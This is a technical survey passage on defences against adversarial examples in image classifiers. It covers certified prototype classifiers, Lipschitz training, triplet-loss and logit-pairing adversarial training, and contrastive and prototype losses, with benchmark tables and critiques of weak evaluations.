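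Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which it can also guarantee the required radius. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Voráček and Hein list these figures for their method, an earlier prototype method by Saralajew and colleagues, and neural networks with Lipschitz bounds by Leino and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues:

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified at 1.58 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.14 |
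|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein | 97.3% | 73.0% | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| Saralajew's prototypes | 95.8% | 67.1% | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| Leino's network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Huang's network | 96.3% | 55.8% | 77.4% | 60.7% |

On MNIST, the prototypes beat both networks and lose little clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they misclassify about half the unattacked images, because pixel distance poorly reflects what a photograph shows. The networks do better but are still well below the roughly 95% accuracy of an undefended network, and their guarantee covers only a small radius.

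The figure for Saralajew's prototypes depends heavily on the choice of bound. The half-gap formula certified only 34.4% on MNIST at the same radius, and the exact calculation raised this to 67.1% without retraining.

Voráček and Hein also placed prototypes in the feature space of AlexNet, a fixed image network, because distances there match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy was 40.5% against changes limited by distance in that feature space. The certificate was correct for distances between features, but nothing limited how far a small pixel change could move the features. Under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, the usual pixel budget.

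### Networks that limit stretching by design

Certifying robustness from deep features requires a known upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, K. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes a defence that runs a nearest-neighbour classifier on the features of a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A difference in feature distances then translates directly into a certified radius in pixel space.

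Lipschitz networks are usually built by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of the constants can't exceed 1. But many layers then shrink distances far more than necessary, which leaves the classes too close together. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve every length, but keeping them orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the matrices so that they stay very nearly orthogonal, and replace convolutions with shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, it was up to 8 points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks. That radius is still small for a full-size photograph, since a change of length 1 spread evenly over a 224×224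 colour image moves each value by less than one step out of 255.

### Penalising the stretch during training

A cheaper approach is to penalise stretching without guaranteeing a limit. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to each training image $x$ to get a neighbour $y$, and include this term in the loss:

$$\Big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\|^2 - L^2\|x - y\|^2\Big]_+$$

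Here $\phi$ is the feature map and $L$ is the desired limit, set to 0.032. The brackets make the term zero when the pair is within the limit. After this training, they freeze the network and learn one prototype per class, each an image that the network maps into feature space.

On MNIST, the prototype classifier trained with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while every network trained without it fell to about zero. Its clean accuracy was 98.09%, slightly above the 97.82% of the same classifier without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 79.18% to 76.49% and did not change the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier, which was 0.194 in both cases.

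The penalty didn't enforce its limit, so the theoretical radius doesn't apply. Increasing its weight brought more pairs within the limit, at a growing cost on photographs:

| Weight | MNIST pairs over the limit | MNIST clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 pairs over the limit | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.47% | 100% | 78.12% |
| 10 (used in the tests) | 25.2% | 98.32% | 95.2% | 75.54% |
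| 100 | 4.1% | 98.08% | 40.1% | 67.00% |

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same increase in weight lowered clean accuracy from 76.36% to 30.69%.

Even if the network complied on all these pairs, we would learn little about the worst case, because the neighbours are random. Suppose a network stretches changes in one direction by K and ignores all others. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 image has only about 1/55 of its length in that direction, so the measured stretch is roughly K/55. Khan and colleagues measured an average of 0.081 on CIFAR-10, which is compatible with a true K above 4. This gap between random and worst-case changes also occurs in practice. In the networks of Su and colleagues, noise barely moved the features, but attacks moved them to another class.

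The results from an earlier version of the method call for more caution. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, presented in April 2026) set $L$ to 1 and tested only the single-step attack. In the November paper, Khan and colleagues warn that their preliminary experiments with $L = 1$ had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the networks look much more robust than they were. They also found that the penalty is almost inactive at that setting. They don't name the April results, but their warning probably applies to them.

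The later tests leave open how much of the remaining gain is real. With one prototype per class, the nearest-prototype rule draws flat boundaries in feature space, as a linear layer does. Yet the prototype classifier usually looked more robust than a linear layer on the same frozen features. Its boundaries may be better placed, or the attacks on it may have been weaker, since they used a different loss for each type of classifier. A poorly chosen loss had already made MMC look robust. Khan and colleagues also used only one random start for each attack and left AutoAttack to future work.

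## Triplet losses with adversarial examples as anchors

Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA) adds a loss on feature distances to adversarial training. The loss includes attacked images, so it depends on how far an attack moves the features, which a loss on clean images can't measure. Mao and colleagues, who developed TLA, found that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 4.8 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training alone. Croce and Hein found a difference of 3.4 points when they ran AutoAttack on both kinds of network.

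### The standard triplet loss

A triplet consists of three images. The anchor $a$ and the positive $p$ belong to the same class, and the negative $n$ belongs to another. If $D$ is the distance between the feature vectors of two images, the loss is

$$L_{trip} = \big[D(a, p) - D(a, n) + \alpha\big]_+$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. The loss is zero if the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin α. Otherwise, training reduces the distance between the anchor and the positive and increases the distance between the anchor and the negative.

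A triplet loss imposes a weaker requirement than tight clustering. Suppose the positive is 0.5 from the anchor, the negative is 2 away and the margin is 1. Then 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Centre loss would still pull the anchor and the positive towards their class centre. A contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images, would still pull them together because it penalises any distance between two images of the same class.

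In *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, Zeng (2025) found that on clean MNIST images, the average squared distance between an image's features and its class mean was 0.0059 with the triplet loss and 0.0030 with the contrastive loss. In *Variance & Greediness*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the features of a fixed image model. The triplet loss left about twice as much spread within classes as the contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, but slightly less on photographs of cars and birds. Neither paper tested attacks. More spread needn't make a network less robust, since Su and colleagues found that TRADES networks could be robust without tight clusters.

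Many triplets have zero loss, so the network learns nothing from them, and a method that uses triplets has to choose them carefully. Zeng reports that 38% of triplets still had a non-zero loss late in training, compared with 65% of the pairs in the contrastive loss. The 2026 paper gives the same two percentages for a different network and training schedule, so they are at best a rough guide.

### One training step of TLA

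On CIFAR-10, TLA processes 50 training images at a time:

1. For each image, pick another clean image of the same class. This is the positive.
2. Attack the original image with PGD, starting from a random point within the budget and raising the cross-entropy loss of the current network. The attacked image is the anchor.
3. Draw 500 more clean images and compute their features. The negative is the image closest to the anchor among those of other classes.
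4. Compute the total loss and update the network's weights.

If $a'$ is the attacked image, $y$ its true class and $h$ the output of the last hidden layer, the total loss is

$$L = L_{CE}(a', y) + \lambda_1 L_{trip}(a', p, n) + \lambda_2\big(\|h(a')\| + \|h(p)\| + \|h(n)\|\big)$$

The first term of the training loss is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second is the triplet loss, with a weight of 2 and a margin of 0.03. The third, with a weight of 0.001, discourages long feature vectors. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, each anchor also belongs to a second triplet, with another positive and the same negative.

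The attacked image is the anchor, so it appears in both distances of the triplet loss. If PGD moves its features out of the right class and into a wrong one, the distance to the positive grows and the distance to the negative shrinks, both of which raise the loss. A network that separates the classes by amplifying small differences also amplifies the attack, and the triplet loss penalises this. The penalty covers only attacks that PGD finds during training, so it gives no guarantee like that of a Lipschitz bound.

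To save computation, TLA attacks only one image in each triplet, and PGD ignores the triplet term when it searches for a perturbation.

### One triplet in degrees

TLA measures distance by the angle θ between two feature vectors:

$$D = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = 1 - |\cos\theta|$$

Suppose the attacked anchor is 40 degrees from the positive and 30 degrees from the negative, so it is closer to the wrong class. The distances are

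$$D(a', p) = 1 - 0.766 = 0.234 \qquad D(a', n) = 1 - 0.866 = 0.134$$

and the triplet loss is 0.234 − 0.134 + 0.03 = 0.130. With its weight of 2, it adds 0.26 to the total. If the positive stays at 40 degrees, the loss reaches zero once the negative is 42.6 degrees away. If the negative stays at 30 degrees, the positive has to come within 26.4 degrees.

A random negative would often be much farther away. At 70 degrees, its distance is 0.658 and the sum in the brackets is −0.394, so the loss is zero. TLA therefore looks for a close negative. Searching the whole training set would find even closer ones but take far too long, and Mao and colleagues note that very hard negatives can slow training considerably.

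Scaling up all the features doesn't change any angle, so the network can't lower the triplet loss that way, as it can with the prototype loss.

The absolute value in the printed formula is odd. Two vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so taking the absolute value makes their distance zero, as if they were identical. A negative at 150 degrees counts as just as close as one at 30 degrees, and the distance is greatest at a right angle. This probably makes little difference in practice. The last hidden layer of the MNIST network replaces negative values with zero, so no two of its feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. Wide residual networks, the type used for CIFAR-10, usually end in a similar function, so nearly opposite features should be rare there too.

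### Results on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues compared TLA with adversarial training alone, using the network design and settings of Madry's group. They also trained one version with a clean image as the anchor and an attacked image as the positive, and another with randomly chosen negatives. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if 20 separate PGD attacks all fail.

| Training | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 restarts |
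|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| TLA | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |
| TLA with a clean anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| TLA with random negatives | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |

Adversarial logit pairing had 45.98% accuracy under the restarts.

The network trained with random negatives appears reasonably robust under a single PGD attack, but the restarts remove nearly all of its advantage. The restarts lower its accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 1.6 for TLA and 0.5 for adversarial training, so the single attack had evidently missed many adversarial examples.

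Using the attacked image as the anchor gains less than one point over using the clean one. This may be no more than variation between training runs, as a second experiment suggests. Mao and colleagues varied the number of images from which TLA chooses its negative, and tested each network with 20 steps of PGD from one start:

| Images to choose from | Seconds per update | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
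| 1 (random) | 1.80 | 81.02% | 49.94% |
| 250 | 2.26 | 86.38% | 50.71% |
| 500 | 2.69 | 88.32% | 50.46% |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 86.71% | 51.22% |
| 2,000 | 5.99 | 87.45% | 50.20% |

They conclude that robustness peaks between 500 and 1,000 images and then falls because the negatives become too hard. But the main TLA network's negatives were also chosen from 500 images, and it scored 51.59% under the same attack, 1.1 points more than the network in the 500 row and higher than any score in the table. The scores for 250 to 2,000 images therefore differ too little to identify the best number. The table also has no results for attacks with restarts, which had exposed the weakness of random negatives.

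The triplet loss's settings seem to matter little on MNIST. Adversarial training alone gave 94.82% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and adding the triplet loss with a weight of 0.025 raised this to 96.31%. Weights from 0.5 to 4 gave between 96.26% and 96.96%. With a weight of 2, accuracy was 96.60% with no margin and 96.72% with the best margin, so the margin added little to the benefit of comparing the two distances. Applying the loss at an earlier layer, or to the logits, lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

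### Smaller gains on other networks

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TLA kept 20.47% accuracy under PGD with restarts, compared with 19.25% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 40.89%, compared with 44.77%. The most effective attack on both networks was a version of C&W limited to the same budget, which left 17.48% for TLA and 17.34% for adversarial training. Under that attack, TLA gained only 0.14 points of robust accuracy, in exchange for a loss of 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Because memory was limited, Mao and colleagues trained TLA by fine-tuning an adversarially trained network, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

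TLA's gain also depends on the network design. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, TLA raised accuracy under PGD from 34.83% to 35.38%, and under C&W by only 0.1 points. On a simple network without convolutions for MNIST, it raised accuracy under PGD from 58.10% to 65.88%. The gain of nearly 5 points on CIFAR-10 came from one large network, and TLA may add much less elsewhere.

### Attacks not used in training

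Mao and colleagues also tested the networks, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with attacks that limit the change in other ways. On CIFAR-10, TLA did better than adversarial training against all four:

| Attack | Limit on | Adversarial training | TLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Number of altered pixels | 40.4% | 48.6% |
| PGD | ℓ2 length | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| C&W | ℓ2 length | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 length | 67.7% | 80.8% |

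The largest gain, 13.1 points, is under DeepFool, which ran for only two steps and was by far the weakest attack on both networks. The 4.3-point gain under PGD is more informative, though PGD ran for only 10 steps. The JSMA figures come from 1,000 images because the attack was slow.

The strength of the ℓ2 attacks is hard to judge. The paper gives their limit on CIFAR-10 as 32. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this would equal 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the usual 0.5. But a change that small shouldn't reduce an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 36.8%, which is lower than its accuracy at the full ℓ∞ budget. The limit may be in other units, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the two networks.

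### Detecting the attacks that succeed

TLA still misclassifies many attacked images, but it should leave their features near the edge of the wrong class, where a detector could flag them. Mao and colleagues measured how far these features were from those of clean images in the wrong class, relative to the average distance between two clean images of that class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ratio was 1.05 for adversarial training and 1.09 for TLA, so both networks placed successful adversarial examples only slightly farther out than typical members of the class.

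The detector used in the test fits one Gaussian distribution to each class, using clean and attacked images. It scores a new image by its density under the best-fitting Gaussian and rejects images with low scores. The test measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen misclassified image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. TLA increased this area by up to 6.45 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.69 on MNIST and 1.37 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the other robust networks.

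The attacks in this test targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to raise the density score, for instance by matching the features of a real image from the wrong class, as Tramèr and colleagues did against other detectors. The test therefore supports TLA only against attackers who don't know about the detector.

### How much of the gain remained

Croce and Hein obtained the TLA network from its authors and ran AutoAttack on it at ε = 8/255. They also tested the network from Madry's group, which has the same design. Its clean accuracy of 87.14% exactly matches that of Mao's baseline, so the two are probably the same network.

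| Attack | Madry's group | TLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 86.21% | −0.93 |
| PGD with 20 restarts (Mao) | 45.21% | 50.03% | 4.82 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 44.75% | 49.65% | 4.90 |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 44.28% | 47.44% | 3.16 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 47.91% | 3.16 |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 56.98% | 3.88 |
| All four | 44.04% | 47.41% | 3.37 |

About 70% of the original gain remained. The rest seems to have depended on the attack's loss function, because the gain is the same under APGD on cross-entropy as in the original test, but about a third smaller under the two targeted attacks. This may be because TLA pushes each attacked image away from the nearest wrong class, while a targeted attack can try the others.

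There is no sign of serious gradient masking. The three white-box attacks left TLA with accuracies within about 2 points of one another, and the black-box Square Attack left accuracy about 9 points higher than the strongest white-box attack did on both networks.

A difference of 3.37 points is 337 of the 10,000 test images, too many to be due to the choice of test images. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the comparison uses one network of each kind, and two TLA networks with the same stated settings differed by 1.1 points. The gain is about three times that difference, so the triplet loss probably helps this network somewhat.

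But other changes to adversarial training help more. As of April 2026, RobustBench ranks TLA 77th of 99 entries, two places above the Madry group's network. TRADES, which also appeared in 2019, scores 53.08% on the same network design at a marginally smaller budget. Mao and colleagues suggested combining TLA with TRADES but left this to future work, so their results don't show whether the triplet loss would improve a stronger form of adversarial training.

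### AT2L

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar method called AT2L. The anchor is again an attacked image, but training pulls it towards its own clean original (the positive), whereas TLA pulls it towards another image of the same class. The negative is a random image from the class that the network mistakes the anchor for. AT2L also keeps a cross-entropy loss on clean images, which TLA drops.

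AT2L measures the distance between two inputs as the largest difference in any single output of the last fully connected layer. Unlike an angle, this distance grows when the outputs are scaled up. Suppose the anchor is a distance of 1 from the positive and 1.5 from the negative, and the margin is 2. The loss is 1 − 1.5 + 2 = 1.5. If the network multiplies all its outputs by four, the distances become 4 and 6 and the loss falls to zero, although the network is no harder to attack.

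An extended version of AT2L trains the network on adversarial examples from several attacks and several network designs, to prepare it for attacks it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues report that this version performs decently against adversarial examples made on other networks, and that no version of AT2L reduces clean accuracy. Keeping clean accuracy intact is unusual for adversarial training, so their training attacks may have been fairly weak.

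The main tests used the single-step fast gradient sign method and C&W. Networks trained on gradient-sign examples showed almost no robustness to C&W, while those trained on C&W examples resisted both attacks. Li and colleagues infer from this that C&W examples reveal more about the decision boundary. But C&W usually has no limit on how much it can change the input, so, as with centre loss, apparent robustness to it may mean only that the search stopped too early.

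Li and colleagues then added the triplet loss to defences that rely on masked gradients. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error rate of a network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training from 20.9% to 13.4% under an iterative attack. The resulting robust accuracy of 86.6% is well above the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench today. The attack was almost certainly too weak, because the original network without the encoding still classified about half the images correctly under it, while an undefended network's accuracy normally falls to about zero. The year before, Athalye and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 30%. Li and colleagues cite that work and acknowledge that such defences had been broken, but they didn't use the attack that broke the encoding for this comparison.

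RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has no entry for AT2L. Without a stronger test, AT2L's results are only weak evidence about whether its choice of positive and negative examples is better than TLA's.

### When the right answer changes

All these methods assume that a change within the perturbation budget never alters the image's correct label. That can fail on MNIST, where a few extra strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. If the network still classifies the image as a 3, it is wrong. An attack that causes this kind of error is called an invariance attack. Ordinary attacks, which change the network's prediction but not the correct label, are called sensitivity attacks.

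Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, use triplets to defend against both kinds of attack. They start from a finding by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues that training against sensitivity attacks within a fixed perturbation budget can make a network more vulnerable to invariance attacks. If the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the training teaches the network to label some images of an 8 as 3.

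The loss has two triplet terms, which use a clean anchor and the same angular distance as TLA. The positive is an image altered by a sensitivity attack in the first term and by an invariance attack in the second. The second term is useful only if the altered image now shows the anchor's class. For example, a 3 that has been changed into an 8 should be a positive for an 8, because pairing it with a 3 would reinforce the model's mistake of still classifying it as a 3. The paper's notation doesn't specify which pairing the loss uses.

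The experiments cover only MNIST, with the fast gradient sign method as the sensitivity attack. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Training | Clean | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity triplet | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both triplets | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The sensitivity triplet alone lowered accuracy under the invariance attack by 3.2 points, which fits the conflict that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described. Adding the invariance triplet more than reversed this loss, with a final gain of 2.1 points over adversarial training. The sensitivity results are much less informative because adversarial training already had 98.95% accuracy under a single-step attack of the same kind used in training, which left little room for improvement. Ovalle and colleagues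 also didn't test PGD.

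## Pairing, contrastive and prototype losses inside adversarial training

TLA compares an attacked image with a different image of the same class. Adversarial logit pairing compares the attacked image with its clean original, contrastive losses compare it with many images at once, and prototype losses compare it with a reference point for its class. Adding these losses to full adversarial training raises robust accuracy under strong attacks by at most about one percentage point.

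### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an attacked image has the same class as the original, but not that the two are nearly the same image. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add this information by penalising the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$L = J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\|^2$$

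Here $J$ is the cross-entropy loss on a batch of $m$ clean images and their attacked copies, $z(x_i)$ and $z(\tilde{x}_i)$ are the logits of a clean image and its copy, and λ is a weight, usually between 0.5 and 1. If an attack raises one logit from 2 to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the squared difference is 16. The network can reduce the penalty by responding less to the attack, but also by shrinking all its logits, since dividing them by ten divides the penalty by a hundred.

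On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on the same mixture of clean and attacked images. The best earlier method reached 1.5%. All the attacks in these tests targeted a particular wrong class and took at most 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released test code used 20 steps of PGD, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of the images as the attacker's target class. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

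Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower near the original image. PGD therefore needed more steps but still succeeded. They also criticised the training for including a cross-entropy loss on clean images, which meant it no longer minimised the worst-case loss alone. They further objected that the training used targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen class and are therefore easier to resist than attacks that can cause any error.

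Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom's group that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, though the attack behind the 27.9% was too short to be reliable. The paper mainly recommends training a network to classify both clean and attacked images, but the released network was also trained differently: it learned to classify only clean images and used attacked ones only in the pairing term.

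### Does pairing help adversarial training?

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained the recommended version themselves and tested it, along with a second released network, on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images at ε = 16/255. The weak attack in the table is 10 steps of targeted PGD from one start, and the strong attack takes 400 larger steps from each of 100 starts.

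| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The same with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network ranks first under the weak attack and last under the strong one. Pairing raises accuracy under attack by 4.1 points when half the training images are clean, but training only on attacked images helps more. Adding pairing to that method raises accuracy under attack by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

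Results are similar on other datasets when training uses only attacked images. Pairing lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, Mao and colleagues found a gain of 0.8 points over adversarial training, while the hypersphere embedding experiments found a loss of 1.7 points.

On MNIST, however, pairing worked even without adversarial classification. A network that classified only clean images but paired them with attacked copies kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from one dataset.

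Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly chosen clean images similar, even if they belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, networks trained with these methods kept 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy respectively under standard PGD, but only 4.1% and 5.0% under an attack with larger steps and 10,000 random starts. For some images, only a few starts led to an adversarial example. A gradient-free attack run once per image left both networks above 44%, so the usual comparison between white-box and black-box attacks would not have revealed how weak they were.

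### Contrastive losses with labels

Logit pairing considers only two versions of one image, so it says nothing about other classes. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each image with every other image in the batch. For an anchor $i$, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

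$z$ is a feature vector scaled to length 1, so each dot product is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. $P(i)$ contains the positives, which are the other images of the anchor's class, including a second randomly altered copy of the anchor. The sum in the denominator covers both positives and negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images.

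For an anchor with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with two positives and 0.3 with one negative, the loss at τ = 0.5 is 0.96. If an attack on the anchor raises its cosine with the negative to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 1.22. The exponential gives similar negatives much more weight than distant ones, so the method doesn't need a separate search for hard negatives like the one in TLA.

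Khosla and colleagues used this loss to improve clean accuracy and resistance to natural image corruptions. The exact form of the loss matters, since averaging over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%.

Adversarial supervised contrastive learning adds attacked images to the batch. The attacked copy of an anchor becomes another positive, and images of other classes, clean or attacked, serve as negatives. *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses both the true labels and the network's predictions to select the pairs. For example, a useful negative for a cat may be a dog that the network currently mistakes for a cat.

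Such mistakes can be hard to find in a small batch. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) creates them instead, by attacking an image of another class until the network assigns it to the anchor's class. In the paper's tests, these attacked negatives gave 63.08% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.64% for random negatives and 61.83% and 62.53% for two rules that choose negatives based on predictions. Training took 9.3 hours with attacked negatives, 6.9 with random ones and more than 11 with either rule. The choice of negatives seems to matter much less here than it did for TLA.

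Labels matter because contrastive learning without them treats other images of the same class as negatives. According to *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022), this spreads each class out and leaves smaller gaps between classes, which makes the network easier to attack. But the gaps between clean images don't reliably predict robustness. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports a measure of the smallest separation between classes on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. On clean test images, an ordinary network scored 1.64 and a TRADES network 1.47. Under attack, the ordinary network's score fell to 0.89, while the TRADES network's stayed at 1.48. Robust accuracy was 4.0% for the ordinary network and 82.5% for the TRADES network.

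### When the clean image moves the wrong way

A loss that pulls a clean image and its attacked copy together also moves the clean image's features towards the attacked ones, if both are free to move. If an attack has moved a truck's features in among the birds, the loss is meant to bring the attacked truck back, but it also draws the clean truck towards the birds. This works against the loss's negative terms, which push the clean truck away from the birds. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) call this conflict identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*.

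Their solution splits the similarity between a clean feature $z$ and its attacked copy $z'$ into two parts:

$$\text{sim}_\alpha(z, z') = \alpha\,\text{sim}(z, \bar{z}') + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(\bar{z}, z')$$

A bar means that training treats the vector as fixed. The two parts have the same value, so α doesn't change the loss, only how much each feature moves. With α = 0.5, both move equally. With α = 0.2, the clean feature receives a fifth of the pull and the attacked one the rest.

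Yu and colleagues found that values of α below 0.5 helped, but performance began to drop once α fell below 0.2. With α = 1, only the clean features moved, and the network eventually gave every image the same features. In a simplified network trained for longer, a fixed α raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at about 50.2%. Increasing α towards 0.5 as the clean and attacked features grew closer gave 79.46% clean accuracy and 51.37% robust accuracy, a robustness gain of about one point.

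These experiments belong to self-supervised learning, where the network first learns features without labels. An attack can't raise the cross-entropy loss without a label, so it raises the contrastive loss instead, making an image's features less like those of its other copies and more like those of other images. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* uses such examples to prepare a network for later training with labels, and Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, examine whether the network stays robust after that later training. When Yu and colleagues tested Fan's method, AdvCL, on CIFAR-10, it had 51.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD with only a final linear layer trained with labels. Adversarially training the whole network with labels raised this to 53.35%, and the best asymmetric version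 reached 54.07%. TRADES, which uses labels throughout, had 53.27%. Learning without labels first is therefore competitive but slow, as AdvCL took 182 seconds per pass through the data on two processors, or about 20 hours for 400 passes. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* aims to reduce this time by training on a well-chosen subset of the images.

### Prototypes that double as classifier weights

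Prototypes can also stop attacked images from shifting the features of clean ones, because training can hold the prototypes still. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP). Each class has one learned vector $c_j$, which serves as both its prototype and its weight vector in the last layer. Training rescales every prototype to a length of 40 at the start of each pass through the data, so the network can't keep lowering its loss indefinitely by moving the prototypes apart, as it can with the prototype conformity loss.

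The logit of class $j$ is $c_j^\top f / 40$, the length of the feature vector $f$ times the cosine of its angle to the prototype. The loss has four parts:

- Cross-entropy, on both clean and attacked images.
- Half the squared distance $\|f - c_y\|^2$ between the features and the true class's prototype, again on both kinds of image. Its weight is 0.1 on CIFAR-10.
- A term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. It adds up the square roots of the differences in each coordinate. The push is therefore strongest between close prototypes: it is four times as strong for a difference of 1 as for a difference of 16.
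- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for the clean image and its attacked copy, which TRADES also uses.

As the method is described, clean images update both the prototypes and the layers that produce the features, while attacked images update only those layers. If an attack moves a truck image's features towards those of birds, training pulls them back towards the truck prototype, which only clean images update. In the published algorithm, however, the prototype update also includes the divergence term, which depends on attacked images.

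Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used each method below to train an 18-layer ResNet, with the same schedule and training attack, and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
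| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

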